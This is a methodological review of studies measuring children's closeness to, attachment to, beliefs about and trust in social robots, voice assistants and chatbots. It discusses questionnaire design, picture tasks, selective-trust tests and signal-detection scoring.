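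Kory Westlund and colleagues propose dropping the secrets question and instead asking children whether the robot would not care about telling anyone its news or would want to tell a friend. The friendly option comes last in their wording, so researchers should reverse the order for half of the children, as with any "X or Y?" question. They should also treat the total score with caution, because a child's total on the first occasion barely predicted the total on the second (the correlation was .05).

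The descriptions children gave the puppet of their friend and of the robot, Tega, became closer in length. Children used about 43 words for their friend and 26 for the robot at first, and 39 and 36 at the end. This change was not statistically significant, and its meaning is doubtful because the content barely changed and the children did not describe the robot much more like a friend. On both occasions, 12 children mentioned the robot's character or intelligence. At the end, 12 described the robot's appearance, while 4 described their friend's. Twenty-nine children talked about things they did with their friend, and 19 about things they did with the robot.

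In the self-disclosure task, the average number of things each child told the robot rose from 1.11 to 1.57 (p = .043). Like Tega's own admissions, most were about skills, such as falling off a bike or not being able to draw a ball, which makes them more like polite replies than confidences. The robot's pauses confused children, and some asked whether it was working properly. Many answered its "Can you tell me...?" with a plain yes or no. The researchers now recommend "What about you? What are things...", followed by "Tell me more". An adult was in the room throughout, which may have made some children say less.

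Children who can't read can also show how close they feel to a robot by choosing seats for themselves and the robot. In *Physical extracurricular activities in educational child-robot interaction* (2016), children received a picture of a classroom with a circle of chairs, and cartoon faces for themselves, the robot and their classmates. They put each face in a seat and explained where they had placed themselves and the robot. An advantage over the overlapping circles is that a child can't put everybody close, because each seat has only two neighbours. The explanation is still necessary, since a child might sit next to the robot to keep an eye on it.

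### Questionnaires for children aged seven to eleven

Older children can answer several questions about the same robot, which lets researchers separate closeness from similar feelings. In *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation*, van Straten, Kühne and colleagues (2020) decided against using the circles because they thought a single picture could not cover everything closeness involves. They also thought that trust in the robot or a sense of being like it probably influenced the answer. They wrote three short scales instead and tested them on 87 Dutch children aged 7 to 11, using Nao, a humanoid robot.

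| Scale | Example | Items | Average out of 5 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | "Nao feels like a friend to me" | 5 | 4.14 | .84 |
| Trust | "I feel that Nao is honest" | 4 | 4.60 | .86 |
| Social support | "If I were in trouble Nao would cheer me up" | 4 | 4.32 | .71 |

The trust scale measures relational trust. Different tests are needed to measure whether children accept what an AI tells them (see "Testing what children believe about an AI and whether they trust its answers").

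After some practice items, an interviewer read out the statements, and children chose one of five bars of increasing height, from "does not apply at all" to "applies completely". The researchers avoided smileys because a happy face can look like the right answer. They also left out negative statements and phrases such as "a bit". A child who considers Nao a complete friend has no good way to answer "Nao feels a bit like a friend", because even the tallest bar would mean that Nao feels only a bit like a friend.

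A factor analysis, which shows which items children answer similarly, sorted the items into the three groups the researchers intended. But the groups overlapped heavily, with correlations from .67 to .77, and the researchers call this result preliminary because the sample was small. The high alpha for closeness probably comes partly from repetition, since "Nao is a friend" and "Nao feels like a friend to me" are nearly the same item.

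As further evidence of validity, more agreeable children reported more closeness (a correlation of .39) and more trust (.47). The researchers had predicted this, because agreeable people tend to form closer and more trusting relationships. However, agreeable children may also be keener to please an interviewer, which would produce the same correlations. Children who were more afraid of the robot felt less close to it, which is harder to explain by a wish to please, although the correlation was only −.23.

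At least one experiment, *Exploring Children's Preferences for Taking Care of a Social Robot* (2022), used both circles and closeness items. Some children did caretaking tasks designed to build a connection with a robot, and others did more practical ones. The first group scored higher on both the circles (4.0 against 2.6) and five closeness items (4.12 against 3.48), and this agreement is mildly encouraging. Only the difference on the circles was statistically significant, but ten children are far too few to show which measure is more sensitive.

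### What a near-maximum score after eight minutes means

The Dutch children spent about eight minutes with the robot Nao, then answered a questionnaire for about 15 minutes. They chatted with Nao and played a game in which they guessed whether its claims, such as "I love to eat fries", were true. Even after this short interaction, the average child agreed strongly that Nao was trustworthy and agreed that it was a friend.

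The children may have meant these answers. Children often call someone a friend after one good game, and Nao had given them no reason to distrust it. But this is not the kind of bond that worries parents. The researchers suspect that the robot's novelty raised the scores, and they expect answers to vary more after several meetings.

Scores this high also make a ceiling effect likely in later studies. If every child gave the maximum for trust, the average would rise from 4.60 to 5, and with a standard deviation of 0.54 this is a rise of only

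(5 − 4.60) / 0.54 = 0.74 standard deviations

Closeness has more room, about 1.25 standard deviations. Both scales have plenty of room to show a fall.

Children don't give every robot such high scores. In *On sharing and caring* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2022), 293 children aged 7 to 10 met Nao at a science museum in Amsterdam. They asked it eight prepared questions over three or four minutes, while it stood still and did not greet them. Closeness averaged 3.52 and trust 3.97, well below the scores in the original study. The settings differed in too many ways to say which difference mattered, but the lower scores are reassuring because they suggest that children are responding to the robot in front of them.

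The best way to interpret a high score is to ask the child the same questions about someone else. *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 US children aged 6 to 10 who had spent about 15 minutes with a robot called Misty. Children first answered each question yes or no, and those who said yes then chose "a little bit", "a medium amount" or "a lot". Splitting each question this way probably makes it easier for the younger children. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 3.

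| | Robot | Close friend | Favourite toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 2.34 | 2.70 | 2.48 |
| Trust | 2.58 | 2.46 | 2.26 |
| Social support | 2.36 | 2.37 | 2.08 |

Misty's closeness score of 2.34 looks like a strong bond only when read on its own, because the toy scored about the same and the friend clearly higher. Misty did match the friend on trust and support, but that is a reason to be cautious about those two scales. The child had met the robot only a quarter of an hour earlier, so unlike a close friend, it had had almost no time to let the child down. The child's answer about whether Misty would help if they were in trouble therefore reflects optimism more than any experience of being helped.

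With chatbots, researchers sometimes ask about closeness after even less contact. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents read two sample chatbot conversations and rated how emotionally close they felt to each chatbot, without having talked to either. Their ratings may well show which style of conversation appeals to teenagers, but they can't show how close users feel to a companion they talk to every night.

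### When trust falls and closeness does not

If closeness and trust are separate feelings, it should be possible to change one without the other. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) came close to showing this. In the study, 144 children aged eight and nine spent about 12 minutes with Nao, which said the same things to all of them. An experimenter interrupted 14 times, telling half of the children unrelated facts about things like colours and fairy tales, and the other half that robots have no favourite things, cannot think for themselves and don't feel anything. At one point the experimenter turned Nao round, and it carried on talking in the wrong direction.

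Children who were told the truth about the Nao robot rated it as much less alive than the other children did (an average of 1.79 out of 5, compared with 2.95). They also trusted it less (3.89 compared with 4.33). They felt slightly less close to it (3.75 compared with 3.89), but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers conclude that children's friendship with a robot doesn't depend on how human they think it is. This is plausible, since children of this age also feel close to pets, television characters and imaginary companions. If they are right, telling children "it's only a machine" makes them more realistic about the robot but no less fond of it. The result also counts against the idea that children just give the answers adults want, because a child trying to please an experimenter who had listed the robot's failings 14 times would probably have lowered both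 scores.

Still, closeness may also have fallen, though by less than trust. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, are −0.10 to 0.38 for the drop in closeness and 0.19 to 0.69 for the drop in trust, so they overlap. It is also unclear why trust fell. The children may have felt that a robot without feelings cannot mean well or, as the researchers suggest, that Nao had been hiding something from them.

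Similarly, children in the museum study trusted Nao more when it asked them questions about themselves, but did not feel any closer to it. Closeness did vary with what the robot said in the study by Flanagan and colleagues, where the robot sometimes lost its camera connection during a game. Children who heard it say that it was scared and ask for help gave it 2.56 out of 3 for closeness, while those who heard it say that it was scared and would just take a guess gave it 2.06. When the robot spoke neutrally, its closeness score was about the same whether or not it asked for help.

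Age complicates all of these comparisons. Flanagan and colleagues found that older children felt less close to the robot. In *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age*, Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 147 children aged 5 to 12 about closeness, trust and support, and their answers also changed with age. A six-year-old and an eleven-year-old may relate to a robot differently, but they also mean different things by "friend". The Dutch researchers hesitate to use their scales outside the age range they tested, partly because words such as "trustworthy" may be too abstract for younger children. Asking about a human friend as well helps separate a change in the relationship from a change in how children use the word. If older children give lower scores to the robot but not to the friend, they have probably not just become stricter about what "friend"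 means.

### From closeness to attachment

A child who strongly agrees that a robot is a friend may never go to it for comfort and may not miss it when it breaks. Van Straten and colleagues wanted to add an attachment scale to the three scales they developed. They took four items from a questionnaire on adolescents' attachment to their peers and turned them into "if" statements, because the children had met the robot only once. Alpha was .49, too low for a usable scale. This corresponds to an average correlation of about .19 between items, compared with about .51 for the closeness items.

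The attachment items also failed to measure anything clearly different from closeness. Their average was 4.13, almost the same as the 4.14 for closeness, and the correlation between the two scales was .58. Unreliable scales make correlations look weaker than they are. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the two alphas multiplied together:

.58 / √(.84 × .49) = .90

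This is only a rough estimate because alpha is so low, but it suggests that the attachment items, to the extent they measured anything consistently, mostly measured closeness. This isn't surprising, because after eight minutes a child has no history of turning to the robot when upset and can only guess whether they would from how much they like it.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no validated questionnaire that measures attachment to AI in children under 12. The closest is a five-item scale for teenagers, which Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) tested on 5,855 participants in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*. They found that it was reliable and worked similarly for both sexes and at different stages of school. A preprint about the scale, *Emotional dependence on AI chatbots*, says it measures adolescents' tendency to rely on chatbots for comfort. This is closer to attachment than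 to dependence, despite the scale's name. For younger children, *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?* presents a validated questionnaire, but it measures trust. Bonding scales also exist for adults (see "Telling dependence from fondness").

Until someone develops a scale for children, the most promising approach is probably to ask whom the child would choose. An adult could lay out pictures of a parent, a friend, a favourite toy and the robot, and ask, "You had a bad dream. Who do you want?" Similar questions about having good news and being ill would show whether the child makes the same choice each time. Nobody has validated these questions for AI, so researchers would need to check the answers against what children do when they are upset (see "Watching what children do").

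Questions about loss are also more relevant to attachment than questions about friendship. Flanagan and colleagues told children that the university was thinking of replacing the robot Misty with a different one, then asked whether they would care and which robot they would rather play the game with. Whether Misty had asked for help or shown emotion made no difference to how much the children cared. They had little to lose after a single game. The same question would be more informative with a child who has had a robot at home for a year, but it could also frighten that child, so the adult would have to make clear that nobody is taking the robot away.

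A child who doesn't want a robot replaced may be worried about the robot. De Freitas argues that AI companions lead people to look after them as well as seek comfort from them, a combination largely missing from other attachments. The Social-Relational Interview touches on this caregiving with a question about whether Tega would be sad without friends. A child who says yes and wants to keep Tega company may be caring for it much as they would care for a doll or a puppy. To distinguish this care from attachment, researchers need to ask who comforts the robot when it is sad and, separately, who comforts the child.

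## Testing what children believe about an AI and whether they trust its answers

A child who comforts a robot that acts sad may believe it can be sad, or may only be playing. To find out, researchers ask children whether an AI is alive, has feelings or makes its own decisions. They usually test whether children trust an AI's answers with a task in which an AI or a person gives right or wrong information and the child decides whether to believe it. These tasks measure epistemic trust, which the robot trust scale in "Measuring closeness and attachment by asking the child" does not.

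### Asking whether an AI thinks, feels or chooses

The most common method is a series of yes-no questions. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, questioned 127 US children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa, the Roomba robot vacuum and the humanoid robot Nao. After a short video of each machine at work, an adult asked whether it could think, feel pain, get hungry, get scared and so on. As in the later study with the robot Misty, children answered in two steps, giving scores from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

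The answers fell into three groups: pain, hunger and fear; thinking, choosing and knowing good from bad; and whether it was okay to hit or yell at the machine. Combining them into one score for human-likeness would lose information, since a child may think that Alexa is clever without thinking that it can be hurt. Answers about getting upset were grouped with answers about thinking for Alexa, but with answers about pain and hunger for the other two machines.

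Whether children think a machine decides for itself is harder to measure. Children heard that someone had programmed a machine to do one thing, such as cleaning only the bedroom, and that the machine was now doing that. An adult asked whether the machine did this on purpose or by accident, and whether it had to do it or could choose not to. Older children were more likely to say "on purpose" but also more likely to say "had to". These answers are consistent if the children took "on purpose" to mean "as designed", a possibility Flanagan and colleagues had foreseen. The question about choice is therefore the better measure.

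About 58% of the children said that Alexa could choose. Across the three machines, the odds of a child saying that a machine could choose fell by 37% with each extra year of age. At that rate, if 80% of five-year-olds said so, about 50% of eight-year-olds would. Some of the younger children may not have understood the story. The adult explained "programmed" only to the 16 children who asked or seemed confused, and 13 of them said that the machines could choose.

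In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, researchers asked children and adults to say in their own words whether Alexa seemed like a real person and why, then sorted the replies into "yes", "a little", "not really" and "no". They found no difference between the age groups, but the estimate was very imprecise. One group's odds of describing Alexa as more human-like could have been anywhere from about a third of the other's to nearly five times as high, so the result doesn't show that children and adults see Alexa in the same way.

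### Yes-saying and how to correct for it

Suppose that 30% of three-year-olds say yes to every question, and that 20% of the others really think a robot has feelings. The share who say that it has feelings will be

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44

This is more than double the true share among the children who answer properly. If the researcher also asks whether a table has feelings, only the yes-sayers should say yes, which gives 30%. The researcher can then recover the true figure:

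(0.44 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.20

A question about a person has the opposite purpose. It identifies children who say no to everything or have stopped listening.

A bias towards answering yes is mainly a problem with the youngest children. *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* (2003) reports four experiments in which two-year-olds consistently tended to say yes and three-year-olds gave mixed results. Four- and five-year-olds showed no bias when they could understand the question, but tended to say no when they couldn't. A five-year-old who says that Alexa has no intentions may therefore just not know the word "intentions". *Three- and 4-year-old children's response tendencies to various interviewers* (Okanda and colleagues, 2013) cites studies that found a yes bias among two- and three-year-olds in Canada, Hungary, Japan and Vietnam. But the evidence conflicts. *Young children's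 response tendencies toward yes-no questions concerning actions* (2019) mentions studies that found a bias towards yes, a bias towards no, or neither. Researchers should therefore measure the bias in the children they study instead of assuming its size.

Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois (2023), in *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*, asked 44 three-year-olds and 45 five-year-olds whether each of four things could talk, had feelings, could think and was alive. Two were robots, Nao and Dash, and two were comparison objects, an unfamiliar animal and a device such as an espresso maker. Dash moves on wheels and looks much less human than Nao. The table gives the average number of yes answers out of four.

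| | Age 3 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| Nao | 2.21 | 1.93 |
| Dash | 2.18 | 1.42 |
| Device | 1.71 | 0.47 |

The five-year-olds treated Nao very differently from a household device, while the three-year-olds said yes almost as often about the device as about Nao. Subtracting the device's score from Nao's leaves 1.46 for the five-year-olds and 0.50 for the three-year-olds. If the researchers had asked only about Nao, the three-year-olds would have seemed slightly more inclined than the five-year-olds to treat it as a living thing. But the three-year-olds averaged about two out of four for everything, which is what guessing would produce, so their answers show very little about what they believe.

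The same problem affects *Between living and nonliving*, in which three-year-olds were more likely than five-year-olds to say that a humanoid robot was alive. The gap was widest for a robot that neither moved nor responded. Younger children may think even a motionless robot is alive, but guessing or a tendency to say yes would also produce this pattern.

Comparing an AI with a person can mislead if children don't think of the person as real. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), 37 US children aged 6 to 10 answered the same eight questions about an AI called SmartBot and a teacher, Ms. Shelby. When asked about making decisions, thinking for oneself and similar abilities, they answered yes 43% of the time for SmartBot and 46% for the teacher. The researchers conclude that children saw the two as similarly capable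 of acting for themselves. But when asked whether the teacher was alive, had feelings, could feel offended and had friends, the children answered yes only 54% of the time, when the figure for a real person should be nearly 100%. They knew her only from a story on a screen and may have thought of her as a made-up character. If so, we can learn little from the comparison about how they see SmartBot beside a real teacher.

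The best design among these studies is probably the interview in *Young Children's Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot*. Children saw pictures of two children, two animals, two robots and two vehicles. For each, an adult asked whether it could think, would feel lonely if everyone left, and could breathe. Breathing is a good check because the right answer is clear for every picture. "Can it talk?" is a poor question to ask about voice assistants because they can talk.

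### Sorting pictures and choosing what goes inside

Researchers can also avoid yes-no questions. Goldman and colleagues showed the same children a picture with a blank square in the middle and asked what went inside, offering a body part, such as a heart, or a machine part, such as gears. Five-year-olds chose the machine part for Nao in an average of 3.16 of four trials. Three-year-olds chose it in 1.96, no better than guessing, though they did slightly better than chance with the animal and the device. Children's choices for Nao had almost no correlation with their answers about whether it could talk, think and feel (−.02), so believing that a robot contains gears doesn't seem to determine whether a child thinks it has feelings.

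In the Picture Sorting Task, children arrange eight pictures in positions 2 to 9 along a line, between a woman at position 1 and a table at position 10. *Assessing Children's Perceptions and Acceptance of a Social Robot* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019) describes using the task with children who had met Tega, the fluffy storytelling robot. The results table gives the pictures' average positions in two studies, one of 86 children who met Tega once and one of 49 children who took part in up to eight sessions.

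| | One session | After eight sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Baby | 2.47 | 2.54 |
| Cat | 4.70 | 4.46 |
| Tega | 4.78 | 6.02 |
| Frog | 5.42 | 5.30 |
| Teddy bear | 5.95 | 6.41 |
| Robot from a film | 6.06 | 5.57 |
| Robot arm | 6.99 | 6.36 |
| Computer | 7.63 | 7.26 |

The baby was placed at one end and the computer at the other, which suggests that most children understood the task. The children also couldn't say yes to everything, since only one picture can go next to the woman. But this means each picture's position depends on the others. The eight positions always average 5.5, so a child who decides the computer is more like a person may move Tega towards the table without thinking any differently about Tega.

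Tega's position differed between the studies but hardly changed over time. Children in the longer study had already put it at 6.17 after one session. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal suggest that Tega seemed more human in the first study because a person controlled it remotely and could respond better. This is plausible, but the first group also met Tega in a laboratory and the second at school.

It is unclear what the line measures. A woman differs from a table in being alive, human, soft and able to move, and children could sort by any of these or by what they like. When the researchers asked several children for their reasons, the children shrugged or said they didn't know. The task shows that children put Tega somewhere between a person and a thing, but not whether they think it can feel.

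### What children say about voice assistants

Children seem to credit Alexa with some ability to think but few bodily feelings. In the study by Flanagan and colleagues, Alexa scored 1.06 out of 3 for having a mind, close to Nao's 1.19 and well above the Roomba vacuum cleaner's 0.66. Alexa's voice apparently made up for its lack of a face or body. But Alexa scored no higher than the Roomba for experiences such as pain and hunger.

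These beliefs weaken with age. The score for having a mind fell by 0.16 with each year of age. If the decline is steady, Alexa's score would fall from about 1.6 at age four (between "a little bit" and "a medium amount") to 0.5 at eleven (between "no" and "a little bit"). In the older group that Langer and colleagues studied, 95% said that SmartBot wasn't alive and 22% said that it had feelings, but about half said that it could think for itself. Researchers shouldn't count the belief that it can think for itself as a mistake, because adults disagree about it too.

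Most children thought it was wrong to hit or yell at any of the machines. Alexa scored 1.95 out of 3 on these questions, and the Roomba scored 1.84 even though children thought it felt very little. These answers may reflect moral concern for machines or the ordinary household rule against hitting things. Asking children whether it is okay to hit a toaster would help distinguish these explanations. Parents' descriptions of how children treat voice assistants at home provide a different kind of evidence (see "Asking parents and teachers").

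### The selective-trust test

To test whether children believe a source, researchers let them find out how accurate it is, then see whether they accept something new from it. The source, or informant, can be a person, a robot or a voice assistant. This needs its own test because knowing what a child thinks an AI is doesn't tell researchers whether the child believes what it says.

1. The informant names several objects that the child already knows. For some children it gives the right names, and for others it makes obvious mistakes, such as calling a ball a book.
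2. The informant gives a made-up name to an object that the child has never seen.
3. A researcher asks the child for the new object's name. A child who uses the informant's word has accepted it, and a child who rejects it or gives another name has refused.

Before the second step, some versions have the child decide whom to ask. This shows whom the child goes to for information, while the third step shows whom the child believes.

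In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) ran the test with 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. Each child met one informant, either the robot Nao or a woman, and that informant was either accurate or inaccurate. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman copied the robot's movements, and a separate experimenter sat next to the child and asked the questions so that they wouldn't feel pressured to agree with the informant.

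Children trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. Those over about four and a half distrusted both the inaccurate robot and the inaccurate woman, while younger children distrusted the inaccurate robot more. *Do children really have a trust bias?*, an earlier abstract by the same researchers and apparently about the same children, reports only that they rejected the inaccurate robot's words but not the inaccurate human's. The abstract pooled the ages, which hid a change that happens during the preschool years.

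*Living in a digital ecology* (Geng, Zeng and Huang, 2025) found something similar in 180 Chinese preschoolers with an average age of just over four. The children were assigned to six conditions, in which a voice assistant, a robot or a human was either accurate or inaccurate. Children took past accuracy into account with both machines, but generally trusted the human even after mistakes. Two studies in different countries suggest that young preschoolers forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. They have years of experience of adults usually being right, and may have assumed the adult was joking.

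It is less clear whether children trust a machine more if they think it has a mind. Geng and colleagues interviewed the children about this before the test, and the answers helped explain how much the children trusted voice assistants and humans. The British Psychological Society describes another study in which young children's trust in a robot depended on both its accuracy and signs that it had a mind of its own. But *Children's trust in and learning from voice assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) found that children's choice of whom to ask was unrelated to their beliefs about what each source could know or think. The interview may also influence the results, because a child who has just been asked whether a robot can think may treat it differently in the test.

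The bigger weakness is that the mistakes, such as calling a ball a book, are obvious even to a four-year-old. A modern chatbot's mistakes are more likely to come in fluent sentences about subjects the child knows little about. A preschooler who stops trusting a robot after it misnames a ball may still believe a chatbot's invented fact about dinosaurs.

### When two informants disagree

In the conflicting-informants version, the child has to choose between two sources. The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?* describes a study at Concordia University in which children watched a video of the robot Nao sitting next to a young woman. Nao named familiar objects correctly and the woman got them wrong. The two then gave different made-up names to unfamiliar objects. Three-year-olds had no clear preference, but five-year-olds tended to choose the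 robot. The New Daily's *Who kids trust* (2023) reports that when the researchers repeated the experiment with a new group and Cozmo, a small truck-shaped robot, the older children again sided with the robot, so it evidently didn't need to look human.

Because the robot was always right and the woman always wrong, the study can't show whether five-year-olds like learning from robots or just avoid people who make mistakes. A study reported in PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* used a better design, which varied whether the robot, the human or both were reliable. Children generally chose whichever had been reliable. When both had been reliable, they chose the robot more often, although older children were more inclined to choose the human.

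The single-informant test shows whether a child would accept an AI's answer with nobody else to ask. The two-informant test shows which informant the child prefers, but not what the child thinks of either one alone. Researchers can reduce this problem by offering "neither" and "both" as answers.

### Which questions children would ask a voice assistant

Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch tested 80 children in each of two studies, half aged four or five and half aged seven or eight. In the first, a voice assistant and a person presented as the experimenter's friend answered the same questions, some about facts and some about the experimenter. Older children trusted the assistant more on facts and the friend more on personal matters. Children also remembered answers better if they had accepted them, so misplaced trust could affect what they learn. In the second study, children chose which of the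 two to ask, and their choices showed the same age pattern.

Older children therefore trusted the assistant more selectively, which a single average for "trust in Alexa" would not show. In *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2025), a later study of 164 seven- to ten-year-olds, children preferred Google's search engine to a person for questions about the past. Their trust in it for current events grew with age. They were more doubtful that either Google or a person could predict the future, but still preferred Google.

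Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, gave 310 US children aged four to six a choice between the voice assistant they knew best and a human, who was another child in the first experiment and a teacher in the second. For each of five topics, such as how fish breathe, an experimenter asked which source the child would rather ask, then read out an explanation from each. One explanation was circular (such as "lights turn on because the switch is on") and the other was not (such as "lights turn on because electricity flows through a complete circuit").

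In both experiments, most children wanted to ask the assistant rather than the teacher, and endorsed more of the assistant's explanations. One child explained a choice by saying, "She's more smarter than five billion teachers." The researchers conclude that children trusted the assistant regardless of the quality of its explanations, but their results are more mixed. In the second experiment, more children favoured the assistant when it gave the better explanations. When the teacher gave the better ones, children were evenly split on who was better at science questions.

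The wording also makes it hard to tell what the children meant. The experimenter measured trust by asking, "Do you like what Alexa or the teacher said?", but a child can like an answer without believing it. The circular explanations weren't false, so accepting them wasn't really a mistake. The assistant was also a familiar brand, while the human was only a picture of "a child like you" or a teacher from the child's school. The order of the names probably matters less. The printed questions put the assistant first, so a tendency to choose the last option would favour the human. UCI News' *If asked the right way, toddlers will choose broccoli over cake* (2019) also reports that this tendency had disappeared by ages three and four in everyday conversations.

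### Scoring whether trust is well placed

A child's trust is well calibrated if the child accepts an AI's true answers more often than its false ones. Suppose three children each hear ten true and ten false answers from a chatbot and decide which to accept.

| | True accepted | False accepted | Correct decisions | Total accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.44 |
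| Leo | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 2.12 |
| Ida | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.44 |

Mia believes whatever the chatbot says, while Leo shows good judgment. If the researcher scored only their responses to true answers, the two would look identical. Counting all correct decisions, meaning true answers believed and false ones rejected, separates them. But it gives Mia the same score as Ida, who believes almost nothing the chatbot says, even though Mia needs to learn to doubt it and Ida is missing out on answers that could help her.

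The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The formula is

d′ = z(share of true answers accepted) − z(share of false answers accepted)

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. For Leo this is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12, and for Mia it is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. A score of 0 means that the child can't tell true answers from false ones at all. Researchers should report d′ together with the total accepted, because Mia and Ida have the same d′.

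Children need some way to tell that the false answers may be wrong. The answers might contradict what the child knows, come from an AI that has just made similar mistakes, or be easy to check in a book. Otherwise, it would be reasonable for a child to accept 8 false answers out of 10. True and false answers should also be about equally long and sound equally sure, or children may judge them by style.

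Ten true and ten false answers are enough to show that Leo wasn't guessing. If he had accepted 11 answers at random, a gap this wide between the numbers of true and false answers he accepted would occur less than 1% of the time. But a child who accepted 7 true and 4 false answers could easily be guessing, since random choices would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 37% of the time. Assessing one child usually takes more questions, though ten of each kind may be enough to compare groups. The same scoring would suit studies of AI tutors, whose mistakes children may copy into their work (see "What studies of AI tutors measure and miss").

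Langer and colleagues used d′ to test whether children could tell human work from AI work. Children saw 128 texts and pictures, half by humans and half by AI, and decided whether each came from the teacher or SmartBot. They were right 49% of the time, compared with 59% for adults. On faces they were right 43% of the time, significantly worse than guessing. This suggests they noticed differences but misread them, perhaps because the AI's faces looked more natural to them.

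The average d′ was −0.08, which means that children said "human" slightly more often for AI content than for human content. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards thinking that content is human, but d′ doesn't measure that bias, since a child who called everything human would score 0. The pictures also came from older AI models, and newer ones may produce different results. The study measured whether children could identify the source, and a child who thinks a person wrote something may still doubt it.

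### What children mean by a trustworthy chatbot

Asking children whether they trust an AI is risky because those who say yes may not mean that its answers are true. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 pupils aged about 8 to 18 build their own chatbots. Of the 34 hobby chatbots made by 10- to 13-year-olds, 10 gave wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose. One pupil called two chatbots "pretty trustworthy" because both did what they were meant to do, even though one was meant to be wrong. This pupil would probably answer yes to "Is your chatbot trustworthy?" while knowing not to believe it.

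The pupils could also set how confident each chatbot sounded and how openly it explained its limits, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Confidence averaged 2.68 among the youngest pupils, 2.62 among the 10- to 13-year-olds and 2.29 among the 14- to 18-year-olds. Average openness rose with age, from 2.18 to 2.28 to 2.59. Younger children may think a trustworthy chatbot is one that sounds confident. However, the oldest group made only 17 chatbots, and the three groups took part in different programmes with different activities.

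If younger children treat confidence as a sign of truth, a selective-trust test should include an AI that gives wrong answers confidently and one that gives right answers hesitantly. In most real conversations, a chatbot's tone may be the only clue a child has to whether its answer is right.

### Believing an answer and telling a secret

A high score on a selective-trust test is not evidence that a child likes an AI or would confide in it. Children can believe everything Alexa says about whales without liking it or wanting to tell it anything, just as they believe a dictionary. A child may also tell a teddy bear secrets without expecting it to know any facts.

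Even the personal questions in the first study by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch tested only whether children thought an assistant or a friend would know more about the experimenter, not whether children would confide in either. A child who trusts a person for that kind of information might still prefer to tell a machine about being bullied, because it won't look shocked. Asking "Could you trust the robot with a secret?" comes closer to measuring that, but as with Tega, the answers may reflect what adults teach children about secrets.

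A test of confiding would need to give the child something private to tell and a choice about telling it. An adult could tell the child about a harmless surprise, such as a present for a classmate, then leave the child with a robot, a friendly person or an ordinary soft toy on different days. Each would ask the same gentle question about what the child had been doing, with the soft toy's words coming from a recording. The researchers would compare how much the child told each one about the surprise with how much the child said about something that wasn't private, because a child who talks more to the robot about everything may just find it easy to talk to.

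The main practical difficulty is that researchers have to know what children say, but children may say less when an adult can hear. A reasonable compromise would be to record the child with the parents' consent while an adult watches from nearby, provided that the researchers tell the child afterwards who has heard the recording. They also need to ask whom the child thinks the robot will tell, because a child who shares the surprise with the robot but not with the person may trust the robot to keep it secret, or may think that telling a machine doesn't count as telling anyone.

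## Watching what children do

Children may say the same things about two toys but treat them very differently. In the early 2000s, 80 children aged from nearly three to six played with a robot dog, Sony's AIBO, and a stuffed dog, and answered the same questions about each. *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children* (Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, 2004) reports that about 66% of answers about the robot credited it with thoughts or feelings, as did 64% of answers about the stuffed dog. But the children flinched from the robot or acted warily towards it 143 times, compared with once for the stuffed dog.

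Watching picks up differences like this, and it works with children who are too young to answer questions. Its main weakness is that a video shows what a child did but not why.

### Turning video into data

Researchers should decide which behaviours to count before they look at the recordings, or they will tend to pick whatever looked striking. A study of a talking toy might count the behaviours listed below.

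| Behaviour | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | The child moves within reach of the toy unprompted | An adult puts the toy in the child's lap |
| Affection | The child hugs, kisses or strokes the toy, or says they love it | The child holds the toy close to hear it |
| Sharing news | The child tells the toy about their own life unprompted | The child answers the toy's question |
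| Frustration | The child repeats a request more loudly, shakes the toy or complains about it | The child shouts as part of a game |
| Turning to an adult | The child looks at or speaks to an adult within ten seconds of something the toy does | The child answers an adult who spoke first |
| Leaving | The child moves out of reach and ignores the toy for 30 seconds | An adult ends the session |

Sharing news differs from the self-disclosure task in "Measuring closeness and attachment by asking the child", where the robot asks first.

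Each definition should describe something a camera can record. Two people can usually agree on whether a child's arms are round a toy, but not on whether the child is attached to it. Even touching can be hard to define. In *Differences in Spontaneous Interactions of Autistic Children*, adults stopped the children from touching a robot called Zeno, so the researchers counted attempts. They defined an attempt as reaching for Zeno, or making any movement whose intent was clear from earlier attempts. Two people could easily disagree about the second kind of attempt, because intent is harder to see than reaching.

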